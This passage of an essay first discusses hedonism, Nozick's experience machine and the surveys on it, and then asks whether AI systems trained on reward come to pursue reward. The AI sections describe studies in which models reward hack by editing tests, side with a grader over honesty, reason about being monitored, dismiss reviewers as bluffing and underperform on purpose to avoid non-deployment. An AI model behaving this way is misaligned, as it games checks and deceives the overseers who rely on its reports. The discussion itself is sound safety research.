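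This reply is correct, but it shows only that such a discovery is possible. Chemists accepted that water is H₂O because this explained how water behaves. Identifying value with positive feedback explains much less. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons also doubt that "good" works like "water". If people on a distant planet used "water" for some other liquid, they wouldn't be disagreeing with us about water. But if they used "good" for whatever rewarded them, and called it good to mock a slow child because everyone else enjoyed it, most of us would think they were wrong about what is good, not that they meant something else by the word. Intuitions about imaginary planets are weak evidence, but this one suggests that people use "good" to argue about what to do, whatever property each side has in mind.

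Moore's argument also doesn't count against many forms of hedonism. A hedonist can agree that "good" doesn't mean "pleasant" and still hold that pleasure is the only thing that is good for people. Testing that view requires a case that separates pleasure from everything else that might be good for them.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing that they were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether people should plug in for life, and expected most to refuse. He thought people want to do things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have experiences.

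The Rotman Institute of Philosophy quotes Nozick as writing that people want the experience of doing something only because they first want to do it. Butler had said much the same about food. But their arguments are about what people want, and the justification claim is about what they have reason to want. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, most people's preference for reality doesn't entail that reality is valuable. At most, the best explanation of the preference is that reality is valuable, so Nozick's argument is weaker if other explanations are plausible. Refusing to enter the machine could also show only that pleasure isn't the sole reason to do things, not that it is no reason at all.

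Most people do refuse the machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's version to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. But about a third of those 66 gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as the worry that the machine might not work properly.

Another possible explanation is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. To test for it, Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in a 2010 study. As The Chronicle of Higher Education described it, a stranger tells you that your whole life has been a computer program and your brain has been in an experience machine all along, then asks whether you would like to leave. De Brigard divided 72 undergraduates into three groups of 24. He told one group nothing about their real lives, told another that they were really in a maximum-security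 prison, and told the third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Only 13% of the prison group chose to leave, compared with half of the Monaco group.

De Brigard concluded that people value the life they have, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) also suggests that people may refuse Nozick's experience machine because they dislike risk, and notes that users find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

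The 2010 results are weaker than they look. With 24 students, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 31% to 69%. Rowland (2017) also observes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the story turns the bias in favour of the machine rather than removing it. If half of the people whose status quo is the machine would still leave it for Monaco, some of them probably do care about reality.

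Weijers tried to remove status quo bias with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences. Of 77 students, 55% thought that the best thing for Boris himself would be to choose the machine, compared with 16% who would have entered Nozick's. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributed 16 of the roughly 40 percentage points of difference to removing distractions from Nozick's story, 12 to asking about a stranger, and 12 to splitting Boris's past between the machine and reality. Only the last change is purely about the status quo, though people may also be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own.

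Rowland also points out that the machine offers Boris a far more enjoyable life, so someone who thinks reality matters might still advise him to choose the machine. Rowland therefore told 81 people recruited online that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 chose reality for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

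The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this study badly flawed because it didn't let people give the hedonist's answer, that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection, replying that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and that people who didn't care should have split about evenly between the boxes. That is a good reply, but the result still can't show *how much* people value reality. Even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose reality here, since Boris loses nothing by it and it might be worth something.

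In a 2018 talk, Weijers reported two further surveys in which the machine again offered much more enjoyment. Of 140 people, 58% said they should stay out. Weijers then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again. Only 32% of this group would stay out.

| Scenario | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
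| Nozick's original | 79 | 84% |
| You are already in the machine; real life not described | 24 | 54% |
| You are already in the machine; real life is prison | 24 | 13% |
| You are already in the machine; real life is wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, who would be much happier in the machine | 77 | 45% |
| Boris, who would be equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
| You would be much happier in the machine | 140 | 58% |
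| The same, and your family and friends have all gone in | 101 | 32% |

The surveys used different kinds of people and different wording, so small differences between rows mean little. The large ones suggest that most people will choose reality if they lose nothing by it, and that many will give it up for enough pleasure, especially once the people they love are gone. Part of what Nozick called a preference for reality therefore seems to be a preference for being with particular people. This is still a problem for hedonism, because the machine would have supplied convincing copies of the missing relatives, and a hedonist shouldn't care whether they were real.

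Professional training doesn't seem to help much. When Guido Löhr tested philosophers for *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, they were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the story. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misimagined the story in some way, compared with 39% of the laypeople.

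The philosopher Matthew Silverstein has defended hedonism differently, by arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. People might have learned to care about the truth because being deceived usually ended badly for them. This is another form of the origin claim, so even if it is correct, it doesn't show that people refuse the machine for the sake of pleasure. But it weakens Nozick's inference, because if past pleasure and pain explain why people prefer reality, we can explain the preference without supposing that reality is valuable.

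### Standards that came from feedback

Silverstein's suggestion is also a problem for the participant in the LessWrong thread, who wanted people to judge their evolved feelings by their own decisions. Parents, teachers and friends used smiles and frowns to train the mind that makes those decisions, so if a history of feedback disqualifies the gambler's craving, it should also disqualify his thrift.

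The critic's best response is that whether a belief or value is sound doesn't depend on whether feedback produced it. A boy who learned his multiplication tables for gold stars has no reason to doubt that seven times eight is fifty-six. So the critic can admit that feedback produced every standard people have and still deny that feedback makes any of them right.

However, the boy can check his answer by counting out seven rows of eight pebbles, and nobody can check the worth of honesty that way. People can still test one value against others. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. The gambler can likewise judge his craving by his concern for his children, without first finding a standard that feedback had no part in shaping.

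A gambler can judge his craving by his concern for his children, but in principle he could also judge that concern by his craving. He would then conclude that buying school shoes wastes money he could bet. There has to be some reason why one of these criticisms deserves more weight than the other.

### Endorsement, desire and objective value

One explanation is that he would stand by his concern for his children after thinking it over, but not by his craving. Christine Korsgaard develops this idea in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), arguing that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to treat it as a reason, and that it becomes a reason only if they endorse acting on it.

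Learning where a value came from is a useful part of this test. If the gambler learns that the manufacturer programmed the reels to stop just short of a jackpot because near misses keep people playing, he will probably think less of his craving. If the chess player learns that her father praised her chess mainly to keep her quiet on Sundays, she may be hurt, but she can still think the game is worth playing. Neither the justification claim nor a blanket suspicion of feedback explains why the same kind of history can undermine one value and leave another intact.

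This account's weakness is that feedback can train endorsement too. A woman whose sect rewarded obedience and shamed doubt may endorse obedience more firmly the longer she reflects. The participant in the thread noticed this difficulty and made an exception for cases in which an influence has already changed someone so much that they endorse the change. But the participant did not say how such a person could tell whether the influence had misled them.

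Desire-based accounts require less of people. In the simplest version, a person has reason to do anything that gets him what he wants, so the gambler's craving gives him a reason even if he despises it. Most defenders therefore count only what a person would want if he were well informed and thinking clearly. That brings their view close to Korsgaard's, and the woman in the sect is a problem for it too, unless better information would change what she wants. Desire-based accounts are often thought to handle the experience machine well, because most people want to live in reality. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they imply that the minority who want to plug in would be better off doing so.

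On objective accounts, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The woman in the sect may then be wrong about her own good, however carefully she reflects. But it is difficult to explain how anyone could know which things are objectively good. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has heavily influenced people's values. If that influence was unrelated to the objective truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence for people to have ended up with the right values. Street's explanation is that people who valued their children's survival had more surviving children, whether or not they were right to value it. She argues that this is simpler than supposing that selection favoured ancestors who could detect the truth. A similar problem arises for values that people learned from praise.

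John Rawls's example of a man who wants only to count blades of grass shows where these accounts disagree. The man is intelligent and knows what else he could do with his life. He wants to count, endorses doing so, enjoys it and gets steady positive feedback from it, but an objectivist can still say that he is wasting his time. Many people would agree. But if someone stopped him from counting and he was miserable, it would be hard to say that this had made his life better. His enjoyment, rather than the feedback itself, seems to give him a reason to count. If counting strengthened his habit without pleasing him, and he saw no point in it, he would be in the same position as Quinn's Radioman.

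## Whether AI systems trained on reward come to pursue reward

A defender of the content claim would say that the man who counts blades of grass ultimately wants the enjoyment, not the count. People who build AI systems face a similar question. Developers train a system by giving it a number, the reward, that is higher when it does a task well. The system might come to pursue the task, the reward, or something else that accompanied both. The difference matters most when achieving one of these doesn't achieve the others, for instance when a model could get full marks for a program that doesn't work.

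### How reward changes a network

Developers mostly train large language models on reward with policy-gradient methods. A policy is whatever turns a situation into a choice of action. Here it is a neural network, and the adjustable numbers inside it, its weights, determine how likely each action is. The system acts, the developers' software works out a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights. Ronald Williams published the basic rule, called REINFORCE, in 1992:

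w ← w + α · r · ∇log p

In this rule, w stands for the weights, r for the reward, and p for the probability the network gave to the action it took. As in the rule for the dog and the bell, α is a step size. The last term, ∇log p, is the direction in which a small change to the weights would make that action more likely.

Suppose a cleaning robot can either put an empty can in the bin or leave it on the floor. It has a single weight, and its probability of binning the can is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If w starts at 0, the probability is 0.5, and ∇log p for binning the can works out at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With α = 1, this is what happens after the robot bins a can:

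| Reward | Change in w | New probability of binning a can |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The rule uses reward only as a multiplier. The network receives the view from the robot's camera but not the reward, which the training software can calculate after the robot has finished. The rule would work just as well if nothing in the network represented reward.

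An agent that plans can instead use a model to predict what its actions would lead to, including how much reward they would bring, and compare plans before it acts. Suppose a planning robot predicts a reward of 1 for binning the can and 10 for pressing a button on its trainer's desk that delivers reward directly. If it picks the plan with the most predicted reward, it will press the button, even if it has never pressed it before. Training has not made the policy-gradient robot any more likely to press the button, because that robot has never pressed it either. Researchers call methods that plan with a model "model-based" and methods that don't "model-free".

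### The pizza test

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that systems trained by reinforcement learning will generally not come to value their reward above everything else. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, a reward optimizer that had learned to eat pizza would rather have the reward and no pizza than the pizza and no reward.

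Turner's main argument is that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it but does not create thoughts about reward that weren't already there. Suppose a man goes out for pizza after work because he thinks it would be fun to see his friends and the pizza shop is nearby. When he takes a bite, the taste triggers reward in his brain, and those thoughts become more likely to guide him next time. If he had gone because he thought the pizza would be rewarding, reward would have strengthened that thought instead, and he would have become a little more like a reward optimizer.

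Likewise, the robot bins cans because it has noticed a can, so training strengthens noticing cans and picking them up. Turner argues that we shouldn't expect it to learn to bin cans *in order to* get reward, just as nobody would expect a robot working in a blue room to bin cans in order to be near blue walls.

Turner argues, against a common objection, that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward. He gives the example of evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. He also points out that if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. So we can't infer what an agent wants from what training selects for, and the example leaves open whether the agent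 will end up wanting reward, the goal or red things.

Turner also considers theorems that prove certain learning algorithms end up with the most rewarding policy. These theorems assume that the agent explores thoroughly enough to discover every large reward. If they applied to people, everyone would eventually travel to another continent for a very rewarding drug found there. Real agents can't try everything; a robot that tried every action, for example, would soon destroy itself.

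Turner adds that a clever agent might protect the goals it already has. A robot that cares about clean floors and understands its own training can foresee that pressing the reward button would make it want to press the button again, leaving the floors dirty. This argument requires the robot to care about floors before it finds out about reward. A language model, however, learns a great deal about reinforcement learning from text before anyone trains it with rewards, so that training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how this would affect his argument.

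Turner's view, like Garson's reinforcement hedonism, allows reward to determine which motives survive without being what those motives are about. But Turner admits that people are often drawn to the reward itself. He thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were very hungry. By that test many people are reward optimizers about pizza, though few parents would make the same choice about their children's welfare. So a single choice can't establish whether an agent is a reward optimizer in general, which is why the definition needs the word "reliably".

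In September 2023 Turner said in an added note that the essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods. This narrows its scope considerably, because it leaves out the robot that plans.

### Why an agent might learn to want reward after all

Turner begins his essay with Sutton and Barto's description of reinforcement learning as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". He thinks this wording has misled many researchers, including Sutton and Barto. Their reward hypothesis, that any goal can be understood as maximizing a single numerical signal, might also seem to conflict with his view.

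An AI system trained on reward doesn't have to pursue reward. Under the reward hypothesis, any goal can be described with numbers, as Sutton and Barto's numbers for wins and losses describe the goal of winning at chess. Whether a program trained on those numbers will aim at the numbers, at winning, or at capturing pieces is a separate question. Even if the hypothesis is true, a designer could write down the right reward and still get a system with the wrong goal.

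The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a more serious objection in the comments on Turner's essay. He expects that if a system understands its situation well, a policy of doing whatever will get reward will outperform a policy of doing the task, and that training will favour whatever performs better. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs during training. The tests for 980 of them pass only programs that do what they should, but the tests for the other 20 are faulty and pass only programs that break the instructions. A model that always does the task gets a total reward of 980, while a model that aims at the score and can tell which tests are faulty gets 1,000. The two models would do equally well only if the tests were perfect, which Christiano calls an extremely strong condition.

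This is a good reason to expect some pressure towards reward-seeking. But the model could also earn the extra 20 by learning a narrow exception, such as "when the test contradicts the instructions, follow the test". It would then have a bad habit with tests but no general aim of scoring well. Training could favour the general aim over a collection of exceptions if faulty graders are common and vary a lot, because one aim would cover every case.

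Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objects that Turner neglects planning. His example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves using a neural network. The network may misjudge a position, but the longer the program searches, the less those errors matter. With unlimited search, it picks the move with the highest true reward. Gwern notes that when such programs are ahead, they will give up pieces or territory to make winning more certain, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin. Turner replied that such a system may still aim at winning, or at something else that accompanied reward in the past, and not at the reward signal.

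Gwern is right that planning can remove proxies such as captured pieces. But chess can't show whether the remaining goal is winning or reward, because the two never differ for AlphaZero. Its search considers only legal moves, so it can't represent interfering with its own score. The example would be more worrying if the program's model of the world included the computer it runs on.

Other critics argue that any AI system capable enough to be dangerous will plan, as people do when they make important decisions, so a conclusion about model-free training won't apply to it. But people plan, and many of them would still refuse Nozick's experience machine, and some give their lives for others. One reply is that people are trying to get the most reward but do it badly. For example, someone who imagines entering the machine might picture his family's distress so vividly that it outweighs all the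 pleasure he would have. That may be true of some people, but without independent evidence, treating every sacrifice as a miscalculation is just an assumption.

### Byrnes's planner

Steve Byrnes, who studies how an AI system might work like a brain, offers a way to reconcile planning with Turner's conclusion. In the comments on Turner's essay, he describes brains as model-based learners with some parts that are innate and others that learn. Genes specify the brainstem circuits that regulate heart rate, since a baby that had to learn this would die. They also specify the reward function, which in people is complicated and involves hunger, sex and friendship, among other things. One of the learning parts builds a model of the world by predicting what will come next, and another uses temporal-difference learning to estimate how good different situations and ideas are.

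Such an agent judges its plans by these learned values. Suppose reward has always followed when the planning robot cleaned a floor. The idea of a clean floor will probably gain value, and the idea of getting reward might too, perhaps to a different degree. Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which ideas will gain value. If only clean floors have, the robot can know that pressing the button would deliver a reward of 10 and still give that plan a low rating, because it would leave the floor dirty. An agent can therefore plan, and have learned everything it values from reward, without wanting reward.

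But the robot's indifference to the button might not last. If it pressed the button once by accident, the large reward would raise the value the robot assigns to pressing. A robot that understood this would have a reason to avoid the button, just as someone who values his job may refuse to try heroin even once.

Christiano doubts that people are good evidence for this picture. He thinks their fear of death and their desire for their children to succeed don't fit well with the theory that all human desires come from learning on an innate reward. Byrnes agrees that innate reward isn't the only influence, but thinks it has an outsized effect on what people want. He would also weaken Turner's claim to say that an agent trained on reward may or may not come to pursue it. The arguments on both sides support only this weaker claim, so we have to look at actual systems to find out whether they pursue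 reward.

### One training record, several goals

Observing a system during training is not enough to determine what goal it has learned. If the grader (the software or person that assigns the reward) approves of the intended behaviour, a system that aims at approval will behave the same way as one that aims at the task.

A well-known example from 2022, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, is the work of Lauro Langosco and colleagues on the video game CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, then "get the coin", "run right" and "get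 reward" all fit the record perfectly. Someone has to change the game to tell them apart:

| What the agent is after | Coin on the right, as in training | Coin moved to the left | Coin on the left, but the agent knows that reward now comes from jumping on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Runs right | Runs left | Runs left |
| The right-hand end | Runs right | Runs right | Runs right |
| Reward | Runs right | Runs left | Jumps on the spot |

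Moving the coin in CoinRun reveals whether an agent has only learned to run right, but it can't distinguish an agent that wants the coin from one that wants reward. To do that, reward has to come from something other than the coin, and the agent has to know this. A small game-playing network probably has no beliefs about where its reward comes from, so CoinRun shows that training can produce a goal that merely accompanied reward, but very little about whether a more knowledgeable system would seek reward itself. Language models do have beliefs about where their reward comes from, and researchers can change them.

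### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organization Apollo Research and at OpenAI, tested whether models do what they believe their grader rewards. They took two copies of a model and trained each a little further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers "list comprehensions", a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer a longer way called a for-loop. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often they used comprehensions:

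gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when users prefer them

For example, if one copy used comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the other in 10%, the gap would be 80 percentage points in favour of the grader. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of 0, and one that followed the users' preference would have a negative gap.

The researchers didn't tell the model in its instructions what the grader liked, because they worried that it wouldn't believe them, or would recognize the test and behave as it thought the testers wanted. They also gave someone else a preference that conflicted with the grader's, because in early attempts the documents described only one authority's preference and the models applied it to everyone. For example, one model the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leaders learned from the documents that an invented European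 law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leaders must support the law, and started using comprehensions to please them.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to modify, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority every time. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. But in three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think they had not trained it thoroughly enough, and the original model already leaned towards the grader. This makes changes in the gap more trustworthy than its size in any one model.

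They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points while it was being trained to be more capable and before any safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or the invented European law. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, how strongly the versions favored one over the other changed much less, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to whatever the documents contained. The increase in siding with the grader was clear in some sets of tasks and doubtful in others.

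Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tried a conflict over honesty. In this task, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can finish the job only by using it. They ran each version about 300 times under each set of beliefs and counted how often it broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and OpenAI's leaders want the task finished |
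|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early version's behaviour depended a little on what it believed about the grader, with a difference of 16 points, compared with 78 points for the late version. A second task, in which the model can falsify records, showed the same pattern.

The right-hand column is close to Turner's pizza test. There, the late version kept its promise 91% of the time, so it usually chose behaviour it believed the grader would reward over the task it believed its developers wanted. Both sets of documents discuss honesty at length but differ in who wants it, and that difference alone changed the late version's rate of broken promises from 9% to 87%. The result therefore can't be explained only by the model becoming more honest from reading about honesty. Højmark and colleagues suspect that this also happened, because the early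 version broke fewer promises after training on either set than it had before.

This is the best evidence so far that training on reward can make a model seek its grader's approval. It has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They studied one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the model in ways they didn't notice. OpenAI also gave o3 safety training before releasing it. The experiment does not show whether the model sought approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

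### Models that think about their grades

Reward can train a policy that does not represent reward, but recent models often do represent it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined the reasoning that o3 wrote before answering. They borrowed the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what to do in it. A model metagames when it reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it, even though nothing in the scenario mentions grading or monitoring.

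Metagaming increased as OpenAI trained o3 to be more capable. In tests of whether the model behaves as intended, the share of answers in which it remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of its training included no such tests. Metagaming also increased where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. In one case, the model wrote that it cared only about its grade for the conversation.

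A model could write about grades without acting on them. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simple test of this. Researchers tell the model what to output, but also give it a hint that its grader will reward an odd number instead. A version of o3 from late in its capability training followed the hint more often than either the early version or the released one. It sometimes did so even after the researchers told it that exploiting the hint would be misaligned, and it would work through a hint written in an unreadable programming language to find out what the grader would reward. When they warned it that people would review its reasoning, it sometimes decided that they were bluffing.

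According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training tasks that are easy to cheat on from those that aren't. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of its grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. In this model, thoughts about the grader were helping to produce reward, so by Turner's own argument, training should strengthen them.

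Finding out *why* a model thinks about its grader is much harder. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seeking, in which a model wants approval for its own sake, from instrumental reward-seeking, in which it wants approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to its weights. Both kinds of model will try to please a grader who has power over them. In principle, someone could tell them apart by convincing the model that its grade would have no consequences. Only a model that wanted approval for its own sake would still have a reason to seek it.

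In practice, o3 was too suspicious for tests like this. In a discussion of the toy environment, one researcher said that almost any question about reward set off long chains of reasoning about what the testers wanted the model to think they wanted. He concluded, "we can't tell what it is". Another participant thought the late version must simply want a high reward on the task in front of it, because a model with a secret long-term aim would have hidden its cheating. The researcher replied that pursuing reward every time might work so well in training that a model with a secret long-term aim would do it too.

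One finding counts against the idea that o3 cared only about its grades. In a test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, the model answers questions after learning that a high score will prevent OpenAI from deploying it. The released o3 behaved in a misaligned way, for instance by answering badly on purpose, in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% at the end of its capability training. The prospect of not being deployed seems to have been part of the reason, and a model that wanted only a good grade on the present task would have no interest in being deployed.

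### Does reward hacking show that a model wants reward?

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal in a way the designers did not intend, such as changing the tests a program has to pass instead of fixing the program. Models now do this often enough that people have asked Turner whether he was wrong in 2022. He has replied that they are confusing this behavior with reward optimization, in which a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the software that calculates it. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test has found an unintended way to produce work that earns reward, and Turner thinks nearly everything researchers have observed is of this kind. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards altering its own reward function, which it very rarely did.

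Turner is also cautious about what models write in their reasoning. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what people have written about AI systems, or seeking reward as a means to something else. The remark counts against his view only if the model wants reward for its own sake.

He is right that reward hacking alone proves little. In the example with 20 faulty tests, a model could learn to follow faulty tests without pursuing reward, just as amphetamine-treated rats pressed a lever for food they no longer liked. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, show how easily such behaviour develops. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the model in the belief experiment, on programming tasks where cheating could earn reward. Training raised its rate of cheating from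 3% to 38% on one set of new tasks, whose tests contradicted the instructions so that only a program that cheated could pass.

Khursheed and colleagues also trained some copies of the model beforehand to follow written principles, including one against gaming evaluations. These copies still learned to cheat on programming tasks, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the principles during the later training. But on short writing tasks, they continued to cheat less than the ordinary model. If training had given them a general desire for reward, we might expect it to affect both kinds of task equally. The results fit better with Turner's view that reward strengthens particular ways of acting in particular situations.

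OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how their test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. An agent that wanted a high score would do this, but so would one that wanted to complete its assignment and had decided that the scorer was an obstacle.

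Other evidence fits Turner's reply less well. Højmark and colleagues obtained two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. They then applied their belief test to short Python tasks and averaged the gaps in favour of the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and the European law:

| Model | Gap before training that led to cheating | Gap after |
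|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The gpt-oss-120b model seems to have learned something more general about pleasing graders than a trick for passing tests. The invented documents did not mention editing tests, and a preference for comprehensions has nothing to do with cheating. If the model had learned only a trick, its grader's preferred style should not have influenced it any more than before. The effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, a model from a different company, and Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that training had affected that model less deeply. Reward hacking is therefore not the same as seeking approval, but training that produces reward hacking can also produce approval-seeking.

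Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study Anthropic published in November 2025, as evidence that models which learn to reward hack can also start to misbehave in situations unlike those they trained on. But when Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave o3 some of the tests from that study, they found no misbehaviour of that kind. They also found very little successful reward hacking during the part of o3's training in which metagaming increased. This supports Turner's distinction between reward hacking and wanting reward, but in a way he would not like, because it suggests that a model can become preoccupied with its grader without cheating much.

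Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already understand the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer by itself. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time, in many different contexts, after ordinary training that never told it to maximize reward. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

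The late version of o3 meets some of these conditions. In the experiment with the promise, it sided with the grader about 90% of the time whichever way the preferences ran, and nobody had trained it to please graders as such. But this evidence covers only two tests of honesty, not many different contexts, and o3 did not have to tamper with anything to side with the grader. The results therefore don't refute Turner's prediction, partly because it requires more than his original definition did. A model that would abandon any task for its grader's approval, but never tampered with the reward function or deceived the grader, would fail the pizza test without refuting the prediction.

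## Whether people's feedback can tell an AI system what they value

Even a model whose only goal was its grader's approval would serve people well if they approved of exactly what they valued. Developers who train a chatbot on people's ratings rely on something close to this assumption. They put the claim that feedback defines value into practice by treating whatever people approve of, click on or rate highly as what they value. They can then see the results of using a definition that philosophers can only argue about.

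### From comparisons to a reward

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give each one a consistent score. Developers therefore collect comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a program that assigns a number, r, to any answer. The usual formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any difference in reward into a probability. If two answers have the same reward, the formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they should choose A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

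Suppose 73 out of 100 patients prefer a reassuring letter about their test results to a more accurate one. A reward model trained on their choices will score the reassuring letter higher by 1, whether the patients valued comfort over accuracy or wrongly believed that the reassuring letter was the accurate one, because the comparisons don't record the patients' reasons.

### Treating means as ends

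A person's reasons also matter when she chooses something as a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues prove that an assistant that confuses means with ends even slightly can produce the worst possible result.

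Their proof uses an imaginary world with three states. The "common state" has a reward of 0, the "instrumental goal" a reward of −1, and the "terminal goal" a large reward, M. At each step, the agent can try to move on or stay where it is. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability, ε. Moving on from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. The worst is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 at every step.

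Suppose an AI assistant manages the diary of a woman whose sister lives abroad. An ordinary day is worth 0 to her, a day of overtime −1, and a day with her sister 20. On any ordinary day she has a 1 in 98 chance of being offered overtime for the next day. One day of overtime pays for a visit, but she can keep working overtime instead of going. If she always goes, a round takes 100 days on average, made up of 98 ordinary days, one day of overtime and one visit. Her average is (20 − 1)/100 = 0.19 a day.

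The overtime has a negative reward but a high value, in the technical sense of future reward, because a visit follows it. Compared with an ordinary day, its value is 18.62. Suppose the assistant's reward function is nine parts true reward and one part value:

| Day | True reward | Value, compared with an ordinary day | Assistant's mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overtime | −1 | 18.62 | 0.96 |
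| With her sister | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

Under the mixed rewards, which look nearly right, the usual round earns an average of (0.96 + 19.98)/100 = 0.21 a day, while endless overtime earns 0.96. The assistant will therefore book overtime forever, and the woman will never see her sister. With these numbers, a mixture containing just 7% value would have the same result. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the share of value, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

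The woman works overtime for money, a learned reinforcer that she wants only as a means. A miser who loved money for its own sake might also choose overtime over a day off, and endless overtime might suit him. An assistant that sees only this choice can't tell the woman from the miser.

Fitting a reward model to comparisons can cause this confusion. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps, such as overtime tomorrow or another ordinary day, and judge them by where they lead, the fitted reward is the value. In that example, the overtime is justified only if a visit is worth at least 1, but the assistant would get stuck whenever a visit was worth more than about 1.01. If people compare longer stretches of events, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and value.

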